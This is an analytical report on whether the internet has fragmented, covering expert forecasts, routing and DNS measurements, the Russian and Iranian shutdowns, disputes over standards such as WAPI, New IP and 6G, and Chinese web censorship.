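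Pew Research Center (2014) also listed broader predictions from the same canvassing. One was that a worldwide "Ubernet" would make borders mean less, and another was that the internet would become "the Internets" as people renegotiated access, systems and principles. Pew classed neither as "less-hopeful". Both can be right if they concern different layers, for instance if people form communities across borders while governments rewrite the rules for platforms.

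### Why 35% of experts is not a 35% chance

The 35% in the 2014 result is the share of respondents who expected things to get worse. It isn't the probability that things would get worse, because a yes-or-no vote doesn't measure how sure each person is. If 100 experts each put the chance of some event at 40%, all of them would answer no and the survey result would be 0%, even though such events should happen 40% of the time.

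The 35% therefore fits a wide range of beliefs, even if everyone answers yes when they think the chance is above half and no when they think it is below. If the 35% who said yes were barely over 50% and everyone else was at zero, the average belief was about 17.5%. If they were certain and everyone else was just under 50%, it was about 67.5%. The range is 50 points wide for any result. For the 52% who agreed about borders, it runs from about 27% to 77%, leaving aside those who didn't answer.

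Even that is generous, because many people in 2010, 2011 and 2014 answered with what they hoped would happen rather than what they believed would happen. If hope made answers only more optimistic, the true share of pessimists was higher than the published share, though nobody can say by how much.

The statements themselves also caused problems. The 2006 statement about networks combined perfect interoperability with cheap mobile service for everyone on earth, so someone who expected the first but doubted the second could not answer accurately. From 2010 to 2011, respondents had to choose between two opposite futures, and Pew Research Center's *Future of the Internet IV* records that the organisers warned them in 2010 that they would probably struggle. The phrase "significant changes for the worse" has no resolution criterion, so two people who agreed on every fact about 2025 could still disagree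 about who was right.

The results also don't extend beyond the people who took part. Respondents volunteered, and many came in through colleagues, who probably shared some of their views. Anderson and Rainie say they cannot compute a margin of error. The canvassings are still more useful than most of the register in one way, because they record which side the majority of a known group took, in fixed words and by a fixed date. That makes it possible to check whether the majority was right without treating its size as a probability.

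### What the respondents thought in 2020

When the first deadline arrived, Vogels, Rainie and Anderson (2020), in *Predicting the Internet*, revisited eight of the old predictions and interviewed nine of the people who had made them. They found that 93% of the world's population could get at least a 3G mobile signal, but only about 54% used the internet in 2019. A gigabyte of mobile data cost from under a dollar in the Democratic Republic of the Congo to about $75 in Zimbabwe. The campaign group Access Now had also counted 213 internet shutdowns in 33 countries in 2019. They concluded that neither of the 2011 futures for technology firms had come about, because some companies helped governments to censor while others gave dissidents an outlet.

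Stowe Boyd, a consultant, wrote in 2011 that "we can expect a fragmented Web". Nine years later he thought it had arrived, describing "a patchwork quilt of government-constrained internets". Clark still spoke of balkanization as a possibility. He saw Russia and China trying to build a domestic internet experience from homegrown applications, and said many smaller countries wanted to do the same but didn't yet know how. "It's not that they want to cut themselves off entirely", he added. Boyd and Clark described much the same world and differed mostly on whether control over what people see is enough to count as more than one internet.

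Jamais Cascio of the Institute for the Future, a forecasting organisation, admitted error most clearly. The strength of authoritarian and nationalist voices online had surprised him, and he said that "a lot of us a decade ago were simply too optimistic". He and others had assumed it was always good for marginalised groups to find each other. Louis Nauges, a French technology strategist, had predicted very fast mobile internet everywhere. He said that in 2006 he had thought more about new technologies than about their effects on society, though he still rated his predictions as reasonably accurate.

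Several of the nine had been sceptics or had foreseen what happened, so they had little to concede about borders. Vogels and colleagues revisited eight predictions, which did not include the end-to-end question or the 2006 statement about national boundaries.

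## Did the network itself come apart?

The boldest forecasts in the register concern the underlying network. Bego expected countries to leave and run independent networks, while Mueller expected the benefits of universal connection to keep routing and names unified. These claims are easier to check than claims about platforms because engineers have published measurements of the network for decades.

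### Counting networks and routes

If a country left the internet, its routes would normally disappear from the global routing table, so a wave of departures should shrink the table. Geoff Huston, chief scientist at APNIC, the address registry for Asia and the Pacific, publishes a count of the routes every January. The figures used here come from *BGP in 2025* (Huston 2026) and cover IPv4, the older address format.

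| January | Networks | Routes |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 72,800 | 906,000 |
| 2023 | 74,200 | 940,000 |
| 2024 | 75,300 | 943,000 |
| 2025 | 76,700 | 996,000 |
| 2026 | 77,900 | 1,050,000 |

A weekly tally from APNIC's router in Japan, posted to RIPE's *routing-wg* mailing list, listed 79,972 networks and 1,089,146 routes on 5 December 2026. Kohler's figure of 120,000 networks is higher, probably because it includes networks that hold a number but announce no routes.

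Growth is much slower than it was in the internet's first thirty years. Huston suggests several reasons, none of them political, including saturated markets and the end of rapid gains in chip performance. The average path between networks got shorter in 2025.

If a large network left the global routing table, it would be hard to miss. When the US Department of Agriculture cleaned up its route announcements on 1 November 2025, every observer saw 3,122 routes disappear. Rostelecom, Russia's largest provider, had about as many routes in the table in December 2026 (3,131), and China Mobile had 14,100, more than any network except Amazon's main one.

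But a route is only an announcement, and packets sent along it may never arrive, which matters a great deal for Iran.

### Which piece would still be the internet?

If a large country did leave, people would argue about which piece was still the internet. *Understanding Partial Reachability in the Internet Core* (Baltra, Heidemann and colleagues, 2026) proposes defining the internet's core as all active addresses that can connect with more than half of the potentially reachable public addresses, where either side must be able to start the connection. Two groups cannot both hold a majority, so there is never more than one core. There would be no core if the internet broke into pieces that each held half or less.

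The United States has 21% of the active IPv4 addresses and China has 17%. Neither could leave and take the core with it, and neither could expel the other alone. Even if both left at once, the remaining countries would still be the core, with more than 60% of the addresses. But a coalition with more than half of the addresses could expel a country.

The rule only determines which part of a divided network would still be called "the internet", so it isn't enough to judge forecasts of a two-way split. If China and its partners left with 30% of the addresses, the other 70% would keep the name, but there would still be two networks.

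Baltra and colleagues also measured smaller breaks. An island is a group of addresses that can reach one another but not the core, and a peninsula can reach only part of the core. In late 2017, six monitoring sites probed five million blocks of addresses every 11 minutes. About 0.075% of the time, some sites could reach a block while others could not, which makes peninsulas about as common as ordinary outages. Most peninsulas lasted less than about an hour, but a few long ones accounted for 90% of total peninsula time.

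The longest example they describe is between two American carriers, Cogent and Hurricane Electric, and involves no government. The two refuse to exchange traffic directly in the newer address format, and neither will send it through a third party. Their customers could not reach each other in that format in 2009 and still couldn't in 2025. This link counts as separate on the three-level scale because someone would have to build the missing connection, and it has passed the ten-year test. Hardly anyone notices, because the same customers can reach each other in the older format.

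The nearest thing to a country-sized island in the data was China in the third quarter of 2017, when most or all of the country stopped answering test packets eight times. Network operators reported no trouble at the time, so web traffic probably continued. Nothing similar has happened since.

### One root, despite the rivals

The DNS root's monitoring system uses about 13,000 probes around the world to query the root servers every few minutes, and between 5 and 8% of the queries fail. Baltra and colleagues traced most of the failures to faulty measurements and persistent gaps in connectivity rather than to trouble at the root. A few hundred probes, for instance, were on networks with no working route to the internet, often because someone had set them up wrongly.

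These measurements show that the common root is reachable, but not that every provider uses it, so attempts to build rival roots matter too.

Entrepreneurs have sold names outside the common root since the 1990s. New.net, which launched in 2001, relied on browser plug-ins and deals with internet providers to make its unofficial domain endings work. Most people could not open addresses with those endings, so website owners had little reason to buy them. Mueller's account of network effects explains this failure well.

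China seemed a more serious rival in early 2006, when its state media reported that it was introducing endings in Chinese characters for "China", "company" and "network", and that users would no longer depend on servers under ICANN's management. Western commentators feared a second root. In practice, Chinese providers made the names work locally, largely by treating them as names under .cn, which was already in the common root. ICANN added the ending for "China" to the common root in 2010 and the other two in 2014. China had wanted names in its own script, so the main reason for a separate system went away once ICANN could provide them.

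### Russia's law and Ukraine's request

Russia has prepared for a break more openly than any other large country. Its "sovereign internet" law, which took effect in November 2019, required providers to install equipment that inspects and filters traffic. The communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, supplies this equipment and controls it centrally. In an emergency, it can also take over traffic routing. These measures and the national DNS are meant to keep Russian networks working among themselves if the foreign links go down.

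The rehearsals did not demonstrate everything the law was meant to achieve. Officials called the first one, in December 2019, a success and said that ordinary users had noticed nothing, but they released little technical detail. Part of that exercise concerned the security of mobile networks and connected devices. During a later test, in December 2024, people in Dagestan and neighbouring republics lost access to many foreign sites and apps for about a day. The state can therefore cut off a region and reconnect it, but this is far from showing that banks, airlines and factories across Russia could manage for a month without foreign connections.

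Ukraine tried to force a break in the network from outside Russia. On 28 February 2022, its digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, asked ICANN to disconnect .ru, its Cyrillic equivalent, the Soviet-era .su and the root server copies in Russia. He also wanted RIPE NCC to withdraw Russian networks' addresses. Both organizations refused, and ICANN's chief executive, Göran Marby, replied that its policies did not allow it to disconnect a country's domains on its own initiative.

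Agreeing to remove Russia's domain endings would probably have caused the split that people feared. Russian names would have stopped working abroad while Russian providers kept them working through the national DNS, leaving two conflicting lists for the same endings. Leaving a name out of Russia's national system only blocks the site, and there is no sign that Russia has also sent existing names to different sites.

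### What happened when American carriers left Russia

Private companies went further than ICANN. *Cogent and Lumen curtail operations in Russia*, by Madory of the monitoring firm Kentik, reports that Cogent ended its business with Russian customers on 4 March 2022 and that Lumen said three days later that it would act too. Lumen was the largest foreign carrier serving Russia, and its customers included Rostelecom and all three big mobile operators. Krebs on Security (2022) quotes Madory calling the step "without precedent in the history of the internet".

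The routing data show a modest effect. CircleID's *How is Russia connected to the wider internet* (2022) compares links between Russian networks and three large carriers on 1 February with those on 19 March.

| Carrier | Links added | Links removed |
|---|---|---|
| Arelion | 6 | 13 |
| Lumen | 2 | 7 |
| Cogent | 0 | 8 |

Some links even grew busier at first. ThousandEyes (2022) found that the number of times Cogent appeared as the next step from Rostelecom in global routing tables rose by more than 140% between 8 February and 8 March. CircleID's article warned that carriers usually sign yearly contracts, so some losses might only show up later.

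Russia stayed online because its providers buy connections from several carriers, so when one leaves, traffic takes another path. The Internet Society (2022) described a much harsher possibility, in which networks along the way refuse any route that originates in Russia. Rostelecom's thousands of routes were still visible from Japan in December 2026, so such refusals were not widespread enough to matter.

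### How long do shutdowns last?

The best evidence for a break-up comes from governments that cut off their own people's internet access. Access Now's *When repression meets resistance* (2026) counts 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, a record, up from 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023. Myanmar had 95 and India 65. At the start of 2026, 75 shutdowns in 33 countries were still in force, up from 54 in 26 countries a year earlier.

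Those totals include blocks on individual platforms as well as disconnections. *Shutdown Trends from 2019 to 2025* (Internet Society and Conexion Segura y Libre, 2026) separates the types. In its data, 83.1% of national shutdowns lasted a day or less, and the longest lasted 102 days. By contrast, the service blocks still in force had a median age of more than 900 days.

The national figure makes the situation look a little better than it is, because Iraq and Syria order many short nationwide shutdowns to stop cheating in school exams, and each counts as much as a wartime blackout. Regional shutdowns can last for years, and nearly all of the longest ones result from conflict.

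| Shutdown | Length | Reversed? |
|---|---|---|
| Tigray, Ethiopia | About 819 days | Yes |
| Jammu and Kashmir, India, from August 2019 | More than 550 days | Yes |
| Al Hudaydah, Yemen, from September 2020 | 523 days | Yes |
| Iran, from 8 January 2026 | 17 to 19 days | Yes, for about a month |
| Iran, from 28 February 2026 | 86 to 88 days | Partly |
| Russian mobile networks, since 2025 | Repeated interruptions | Each time, but they recur |

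### Iran's 88 days

About 90 million people in Iran were offline for most of the first five months of 2026. The first shutdown came during protests, and the second began when the United States and Israel attacked. Counts of how many days the second lasted differ slightly because some start on 28 February and others on 1 March.

*A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) explains how the government cut off access. Almost all foreign traffic passes through a state company's gateway. During protests in 2019, Iran withdrew some of its routes, and the share of its address blocks in the global routing table fell from 85% to 55%. In 2026 the gateway left the route announcements in place but discarded the packets. Between 80 and 88% of Iran's address blocks stayed in the table throughout, so route counts alone would not have revealed the longest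 blackout in Iran's history. Internet-wide scans found about 935,000 Iranian machines before the January shutdown and only about 10,000 in late March.

The recovery was misleading too. Scans after the reopening found 3.6 times as many machines as before the shutdowns, but equipment at the gateway had faked the replies from most of the extra three million.

Traffic came back more slowly. Filterwatch's *Network monitoring May 2026 new hybrid model of internet shutdowns in Iran* (2026) reports that one monitoring service put capacity at 86% of its earlier level, while Kentik's data showed traffic at about 60%. Traffic later settled near 59%, according to Cloudflare's *Natural disasters and government interference* (2026). In January, Iran had also withdrawn nearly all its routes for IPv6, the newer address format, and Cloudflare (2026) found them still missing in late May.

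Gooya News' *اختلال گسترده اینترنت؛ «باز چه خوابی برای ما دیده‌اند؟»* (2026) collected messages from Iranians who reported slow or failing connections again in August 2026. One person wrote that only people with "Internet Pro", a less restricted service for favoured groups, could connect, at about ten times the price. These are individual complaints, not measurements, but they fit a system in which the government rations foreign access instead of switching it on or off.

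Iran could keep this up because its National Information Network, a domestic system, keeps government and essential services running when the foreign links are closed. Under the rule for two systems that run side by side, Iran's network would count as separate if the domestic system were a complete replacement, but it wasn't. OPB's *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions* (2026) describes job losses and young people who lost their online incomes. When the gateway stopped discarding packets on 26 May, connections resumed the same day, with the same addresses. Iran's layer was therefore restricted about as severely as possible, but not separate.

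### Russia's list of permitted sites

Russia's mobile shutdowns are shorter and far more frequent. Access Now had recorded 17 in the country for 2025, but said emerging evidence pointed to hundreds or thousands of disruptions in virtually every region. The government usually says the shutdowns defend against drones, though many took place where there had been no drone attacks.

During a shutdown, mobile users can still open the services on a government "white list". By November 2026 the list had more than 900 entries, including the search company Yandex, the retailer Ozon and the state services portal, according to Kommersant's *Шадаев заявил о близости предела для расширения «белого списка»* (2026). The digital development minister, Maksut Shadaev, said the list could not grow much more because of operators' technical limits.

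One difficulty is that many sites share addresses, so an operator that lets through a permitted shop's address may also let through a banned site or a tool for evading blocks. The Moscow Times' *Интернет-операторам велели создать для россиян отдельную сеть из сайтов «белого списка»* (2026) reported that in August the ministry told hosting companies to move permitted sites into separate address ranges. The sites would keep ordinary internet addresses, despite the headline's phrase "separate network". The change would make it much easier to cut off everything else, and a permanent white list would be a bigger step than anything in the 2019 law.

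So far the restrictions have been temporary. Vedomosti's *Как прошли три дня ограничений мобильного интернета* (2026) covered three days of restrictions in late October. On 23 November people in Moscow and St Petersburg reported trouble with both home and mobile connections, according to Meduza's *Moscow and St. Petersburg residents report disruptions to mobile and home internet* (2026). The cause was unknown, so that episode may not have been a shutdown.

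### Do private company networks split the internet from within?

Some people expect companies to cause the break instead. Google, Amazon and others run their own long-distance networks, and content delivery networks (CDNs) keep copies of popular sites close to users. A video can travel from a company's network straight to the viewer's provider without crossing shared links. Huston's shorter paths are consistent with this. Amazon's main network announces almost 5% of all addresses in the older format.

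This concentration is worth worrying about, but the companies have not left the common system. Their networks use the same addressing, routing and naming systems as everyone else's, and customers on any provider can reach them. Amazon announces more routes than any other network because it wants to be reachable. In 2001 Crews imagined separate private networks, but the companies that could afford to build them connected them to the public internet.

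*This internet, on the ground* (2021) makes a better case against CDNs by arguing that they are worldwide points of control. CDNs can treat users differently based on where they are, what they request and what they have browsed elsewhere. If a government ordered a few CDNs to refuse a country's users, those users would lose much of the popular web even with every route still in place. This would require far fewer people to cooperate than persuading thousands of networks to drop the country's routes.

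### The verdict on routing and names

Routing is shared across most of the world but restricted in Iran, and in Russia whenever mobile operators fall back on the white list. The DNS root is still shared. No country that was on the internet in 2001 has separated in either layer and stayed separate, although North Korea's public was never connected. The only lasting separation in the measurements comes from a dispute between Cogent and Hurricane Electric, and it affects a single address format.

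Iran's shutdown calls for some caution about this verdict. The government kept a country of 90 million people off the internet for nearly three months, and the routing table barely changed. If a government did the same for ten years, the layer would have split for its people, even though the number of networks and routes might still be growing.

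## Did technical standards divide?

A rival technical standard is the most plausible way for a country to split from the internet permanently, because nobody can reverse it by lifting an order. When Iran's gateway stopped discarding packets, connections came back the same day. If a country had filled its homes, phone masts and factories with equipment that used an incompatible protocol, reconnecting would mean replacing the equipment or building translators. That could take years, and by then companies and officials would have a stake in keeping the separate system.

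### Why firms prefer a shared standard

The internet's protocols once had an official rival. According to Kohler, Britain made the case for a global networking standard in 1977 at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which published its model, Open Systems Interconnection, in 1984. The European Economic Community backed the protocols built on it. But American computer firms already knew the internet's protocols, and rapid growth in the 1990s gave the internet's protocols so many users that everyone else adopted them, despite the official support for the alternative.

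Manufacturers also lose money by leaving a shared standard, because a firm that builds to one can sell the same phone or base station almost anywhere. Paul Dabbar, the US deputy commerce secretary, urged allies in October 2026 to coordinate on equipment for 6G, the next generation of mobile networks. Keith (2026) reported in *Commerce Official Dabbar Says Allies Must Coordinate on 6G Equipment* that shared standards could help American and allied suppliers gain scale and compete abroad. The same is true for Chinese exporters.

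Patent income also gives Huawei a reason to favor shared standards, because it would have much less to license abroad if other countries used a different one. A standard-essential patent covers something that every product built to the standard must use, so its owner can collect royalties on all of them, on terms that are supposed to be fair and reasonable. Huawei owns more 5G patent families than any other company, according to a LexisNexis analysis described by MLex (2026), although Qualcomm ranks first when patents are weighted by quality.

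Finally, a firm or country that adopts its own technical standard has to pay for its own chips, base stations, phones and testing. China has tried this, so figures on the cost are available.

### WAPI, China's own Wi-Fi security

In December 2003 the Chinese government announced that all wireless network equipment sold in the country would have to use a Chinese security standard called WAPI. Foreign firms could get the technology only by partnering with one of about two dozen Chinese companies that the government had chosen, as Cromer (2005) explains in *China's WAPI Policy*. The government gave security as its reason. Wi-Fi's original encryption was weak, but Cromer found it unclear whether WAPI was better.

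China's wireless authentication rule raised fears that the market for wireless equipment would divide, with one set of products for China and another for everyone else. Foreign firms also risked handing technology to Chinese competitors. The rule was due to take effect in June 2004, but in April China agreed to postpone it indefinitely after talks with American trade officials, according to Converge Digest's *China Backs Down on Wireless Authentication Standard* (2004).

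China then proposed WAPI to ISO as an international standard. It competed there with 802.11i, the security standard written by the IEEE, the engineering association behind Wi-Fi. The Dutch trade publication Computable reported that 86% of ISO members supported 802.11i and 22% supported WAPI, with some backing both. China appealed, and Route Fifty's *More WiFi* (2006) reports that the Chinese delegation walked out of the appeal meeting in the Czech Republic.

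China removed one obstacle to WAPI by declassifying its encryption method in 2006, and it resubmitted the standard in 2009. According to the Linux kernel documentation, a majority voted in favour in January 2010, despite objections from the American and British standards bodies that it would be hard to keep in step with the IEEE's updates. Ordinary Wi-Fi was already in use all over the world by then, and it remained so after the vote.

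### TD-SCDMA, and the return to shared 4G and 5G

China went much further with mobile phones. In January 2006 it declared TD-SCDMA, which was developed in China, an officially backed standard for third-generation (3G) mobile networks. *China salutes TD-SCDMA wireless standard* (2006) reports a plan to have a stand-alone network running before the 2008 Olympics. Suppliers of the two established Western rivals, W-CDMA and CDMA2000, stood to lose sales in a booming market.

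The network opened in 2009, and many experts and officials promoted it as a new platform for the world, but only China Mobile had to use it. The government gave China's two other operators licences for the Western standards, according to RCR Wireless News' *RIP*, so the country as a whole was never committed to its own technology.

Caixin's *China Mobile's Dead End on the 3G Highway* (2014) puts China Mobile's total investment in TD-SCDMA, China's home-grown 3G standard, at an estimated 200 billion yuan (about $32 billion), including the promotion of compatible phones. It got little for the money. TeleGeography's *4G Breaks Through That Great Chinese Wall* notes that TD-SCDMA was never widely deployed outside China. GSMA Intelligence, the research arm of the mobile operators' association, found that China Mobile needed 14 quarters to move a tenth of its 2G connections to 3G, and expected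 the same step from 3G to 4G to take about half as long. In 2014 the company decided to phase out its TD-SCDMA network. Marukawa (2014) found that China's home-grown standards had little negative effect on foreign industries.

For 4G, all three Chinese operators adopted LTE, the standard that most of the world used. LTE comes in two versions. One uses separate frequencies for sending and receiving, and the other alternates between the two on a single frequency. China Mobile had the single-frequency version, and Chinese regulators withheld licences for the other from its two rivals until February 2015, more than a year after licensing the single-frequency version. That was industrial policy too, but GSMA Intelligence considers the two versions essentially the same standard, so China could favour one without isolating its phone makers.

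Tension over Huawei revived fears that 5G standards would split. Sihan Bo Chen, who headed the mobile operators' association in Greater China, thought a geographic split was unlikely, according to South China Morning Post's *5G global standards won't split despite scrutiny of Chinese telecoms gear makers* (2021). Chen was right, as operators everywhere built 5G to the specifications of 3GPP, a partnership of seven regional standards organisations, including China's.

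### New IP

New IP was potentially more serious, because every network on the internet depends on the Internet Protocol. In September 2019 Huawei, China Mobile, China Unicom and China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology asked the ITU's standards arm to start designing a new network with a new protocol system. In January 2020 Huawei proposed developing new protocols "by extending and redesigning the traditional IP", as the Internet Society quotes it, for a "new Internet" by 2030. Today's internet doesn't guarantee that a packet will arrive on time, or at all, so wanting something better for demanding services was understandable in itself.

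The Internet Society (2020) warned that the result would probably be several networks that could not work together. It wanted the ITU to finish studying what future services needed, then take the work to the bodies already dealing with it. ETNO (2024), the association of European telecom operators, opposes the plan, arguing that the need for it has yet to be assessed and that moving responsibility from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) to the ITU would duplicate work.

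Critics also suspected that the aim was tighter state control. That remains possible, but China already censors effectively over the existing protocol. Huawei also had a commercial motive, because a company that writes the next standard is well placed to sell the equipment for it.

In July 2020 the proposal's supporters renamed it "Future Vertical Communications Networks", according to Badran (2022). The new name made it sound more like a plan for specialised networks than a replacement for the internet. The change did not win enough support. RIPE NCC, which takes part in the ITU's standards work, reported that the revised work plan left out the questions that had not reached consensus.

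The idea survived the rejection of the original proposal. DNS Research Federation's *Standards* argues that its supporters broke it into smaller parts and presented them to several standards organisations, with related proposals still reaching an ITU study group in July 2022. These efforts have not produced a second internet.

### 6G and the newest disputes

The current argument is about 6G. Schindler (2024) described talk of competing technologies in *6G split talk underlines risky work of standards-setting*, although a Chinese vice minister had just called for a "unified global 6G standard". MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, thinks complete fragmentation is unlikely because most states cannot dictate their own standards. It considers two blocs, one around the United States and one around China, more likely, an outcome closer to Eric Schmidt's two internets.

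American officials have used language that fits this forecast. According to MeriTalk, Arielle Roth, who heads the US telecommunications agency NTIA, said in March 2026 that two models of 6G had emerged as the global standards for connectivity, one software-based and the other older and hardware-driven. In July, 25 governments, including Japan, South Korea, Germany and Britain, signed NTIA's *Call to Action for 6G Leadership and Security* (2026), which says the future of wireless communications should be "shaped by like-minded nations".

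The Call to Action for 6G Leadership and Security is less divisive than the talk around it. Its signatories say they should avoid duplicating the industry bodies that develop 6G, and they list promoting global standards inside those bodies as a possible later step. Each government can still take its own position there. IEEE ComSoc's *How NTIA "Call to Action for 6G Leadership and Security" might influence* notes that the group writes no specifications and that India, Vietnam and Taiwan have not signed. So far it looks like a plan to get the group's preferred standards adopted within 3GPP.

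China is also preparing hard for that argument. On 17 November 2026 it approved 6G pilots in eight provinces and municipalities, and Lan (2026) says in *The 6G pilot* that their purpose includes turning patents into standards proposals. By mid-2025, Chinese applicants had filed 40.3% of the world's roughly 38,000 6G patent applications. Lan, writing in the state magazine *Beijing Review*, concedes that no country's proposal is likely to prevail alone.

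The real disagreements over 6G are about frequencies and the place of AI in the network. In *6G standards face fragmentation risk amid spectrum and AI disputes, Téral says*, Tomás (2026) reports the analyst Téral's warning that these disputes could fragment the standards. A dispute over frequencies need not split them, since phones already handle different bands in different countries. The dispute over AI could matter more. ABI Research describes two competing designs for building AI into the core of a 6G network, and says 3GPP approved both for study in parallel. The participants did agree that operators must be able to override the AI or switch it off.

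In June 2026, 3GPP set the timetable for its first 6G specifications. According to Qualcomm's *Building the 6G standard* (2026), the design builds directly on 5G, and its requirements should stabilize into 2029. The ITU will accept candidate technologies from February 2027 to February 2029. A rival candidate from a Chinese-led group in that period would be an early sign that the group wanted its own 6G, though TD-SCDMA showed that a rival standard can exist without dividing the world for long.

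Chinese engineers are also taking new proposals for the internet's protocols to the IETF. China's domain name registry hosted the IETF's meeting in Shenzhen in March 2026. During the meeting, the Chinese company ZoTrus (2026) promoted a draft that combines SM2, a Chinese encryption method, with ML-KEM, an American standard meant to withstand quantum computers. Twenty years earlier, by contrast, China had tried to make a secret cipher compulsory at home.

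### Did China leave the shared bodies?

Chinese engineers spent more time at 3GPP, one of the common standards bodies. They would probably have spent less if China were preparing to leave. The figures up to 2021 come from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation, and the last figure is a count from the list of officials published by 3GPP (2025).

| Year | Chinese share of 3GPP chairs and vice-chairs |
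|---|---|
| 2012 | 17% |
| 2017 | 19% |
| 2021 | 36% |
| 2025 | 34% (19 of 56 posts) |

The share nearly doubled between 2017 and 2021, as a two-way split became a popular forecast because of the trade war and the sanctions on Huawei, and has stayed about level since. Counting Motorola Mobility, which the Chinese company Lenovo owns, would raise the 2025 figure to 36%.

People in China made up 14.6% of IETF draft authors over all years, according to the IETF's *Internet-Draft and RFC statistics*. In the IETF's figures for roughly the five years to April 2024, they were 26.2% of document authors, almost the same as the European Union's 26.3%. These numbers are rough, because the IETF doesn't know the country of 42% of the recent authors and the two sets don't cover exactly the same documents, but China's share has fairly clearly grown. The IETF's *China* (2013) had already said that Chinese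 authors of its published documents would soon rank second to Americans.

China has also gained influence at the ITU. A Chinese brochure published by ITU (2026) reports over 140 Chinese members and 25 Chinese experts who chair or vice-chair ITU groups.

The forecasts of a split imply some movement out of the common bodies, and these numbers don't show any. Taking part in them doesn't prove that a country couldn't leave, though. China could keep sending engineers to 3GPP while testing a fallback at home.

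### Influence without a split

A critic could reply that if Chinese firms hold a third of the leadership posts, they could change the shared standards without anyone needing to build a rival. According to Kohler, this might matter because protocols that give more power to companies in the middle of the network would let internet providers control traffic more finely. Governments can put pressure on providers, so surveillance and censorship would get easier. Every country that used the standard would get the same feature.

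The evidence that Chinese firms can push whatever they like through standards bodies is weak. ABI Research's *Top Three 5G 3GPP Contributors* counts 95,411 submissions from Huawei between 2016 and June 2024, against 78,046 from Ericsson and 54,892 from Nokia. 3GPP approved 39% of Huawei's submissions, 37% of Ericsson's and 37% of Nokia's. Huawei's influence therefore comes mostly from submitting more. These totals are a crude measure, though, because a minor correction counts the same as a central part of the radio design.

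The objection is right that a layer can stay common while the shared system becomes worse for privacy or free speech, which the three-level scale does not capture. But that doesn't support the forecasts of separate networks. Influence over standards would lead to a split only if the losing side became unhappy enough to leave and build its own standard, and after New IP the losing side mostly came back with smaller proposals.

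### The verdict on standards

Technical standards have stayed common. WAPI never became compulsory on the terms announced in 2003, and New IP never replaced the Internet Protocol. TD-SCDMA created a separate 3G radio system for one Chinese operator, but the operator began to retire it after five years, short of the ten needed for a split to count as permanent. While the system was in use, the operator's customers could still call and exchange data with people on other networks.

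The equipment market is less open than the standards. Some governments exclude Chinese suppliers they consider risky, even though those suppliers' equipment follows the same specifications. 6G could still split into rival standards, but if separate networks opened in 2030, nobody could call the split permanent before 2040.

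## Did websites, apps and platforms divide by country?

Forecasts of division were more accurate for websites, apps and platforms than for any other layer of the internet. Shared standards let almost any phone connect in almost any country, but what its owner can open varies a great deal. Governments that restrict the internet mostly do it at this level, because blocking a foreign platform disrupts far less than running a separate root or protocol. The country keeps its email and trade links and loses one service, for which a local company may already offer a substitute.

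### How the Great Firewall blocks a site

The Great Firewall is the popular name for the equipment that filters China's internet traffic. Most of the filtering happens in the networks that carry traffic across the border, and some happens in provincial networks, according to research reviewed in *Large-scale Spatiotemporal Characterization of Inconsistencies in the World's Largest Firewall* (2014). The equipment can tamper with the lookup of a site's name, block the site's address or disrupt the connection to it.

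Domain names are the easiest target for censors. The original domain name system doesn't encrypt queries, so equipment along the route can read which site someone wants and send back a forged reply. *Measuring the Accessibility of Domain Name Encryption and Its Impact on Internet Filtering* (2022) explains that the reply may contain an address that leads nowhere, an address the censor controls, or an error code. The forgery works if it arrives before the real reply. Switching to a foreign resolver doesn't help much, because the query still has to cross the border. *Measuring I2P Censorship at a Global Scale* (2019) found forged replies to queries sent to resolvers that people often use to get around local censorship.

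Forged answers can also interfere with communication outside China, as researchers found when they sent queries to several million Chinese addresses. This is a milder version of what happened when Pakistan's block on YouTube leaked.

Some users already know a site's address, so the firewall also blocks connections by address. Routers can drop packets sent to a forbidden address, or the firewall can forge a "reset", a short packet that makes a computer end the connection. Blocking one address may also block thousands of other sites that share it.

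The firewall can block more precisely by reading the start of a connection. A browser has to send the name of the site it is requesting, because many sites share one server. The name is in the request on an unencrypted connection, and it is usually still readable in the opening exchange of an encrypted one, in a field called SNI. When the equipment detects a forbidden name, it sends resets, which are signals to close the connection. In 2006 Clayton, Murdoch and Watson showed that computers could defeat the firewall's keyword filter by ignoring these resets.

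China often combines blocking methods. By 2019 it was using both forged DNS responses and SNI filtering against every Wikipedia domain, though it did not use both against every blocked site. Since 2020 it has blocked one technique for encrypting the SNI field, and in late 2021 it started blocking some connections merely because their entire contents looked encrypted.

China's filtering doesn't need a second DNS root or a different protocol. If China switched the equipment off, the blocked sites would load again almost immediately. The filtering is therefore a restriction, but that doesn't settle how to classify the platforms that grew up behind it.

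### The services missing from China

| Service | Blocked in China since | Main Chinese counterparts |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 2009 | Youku, Bilibili |
| Facebook and Twitter (now X) | 2009 | WeChat, Weibo |
| Google Search | 2014, after Google moved it to Hong Kong in 2010 | Baidu |
| Instagram | 2014 | Xiaohongshu, Douyin |
| WhatsApp | 2017 | WeChat |
| Wikipedia in all languages | 2019 | Baidu Baike |

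Netflix never launched its service in China. Other American firms stayed by accepting Chinese rules. Apple, for example, removes apps from its Chinese store when the authorities demand it, and Microsoft runs a censored version of its Bing search engine.

The barrier works mainly in one direction. People abroad can install WeChat and read Weibo, but people in China cannot ordinarily use WhatsApp or X. Some Chinese companies also keep the two markets apart themselves. ByteDance, for example, runs Douyin for users in China and TikTok for users elsewhere.

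### What people visit elsewhere

The sites people use are one sign of whether the rest of the world is dividing too. *A World Wide View of Browsing the World Wide Web* (Ruth, Fass and colleagues, 2022) compared the most popular sites in 45 countries between September 2021 and February 2022, using data from several hundred million Google Chrome users who had agreed to share it. On Windows computers, Google had the most page loads in every country except South Korea, where the local search engine Naver came first. People spent the most time on YouTube in 40 countries and on Google in the other five. In a typical country, six or seven of the top ten sites were popular worldwide.

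Further down the rankings, the web looks much more national. Between ranks 101 and 200, at least about two-thirds of the sites were popular only in particular countries. About 24,000 sites made the top 1,000 in at least one country, and 54% of those were not in the top 10,000 in any other country.

Counting this as fragmentation would be a mistake, because rankings reflect people's choices as well as government restrictions. The national sites include banks, newspapers, government offices and classified ads, and a Brazilian has little reason to visit a Czech bank's website even though nothing prevents it. South Koreans can open Google, but many still prefer Naver.

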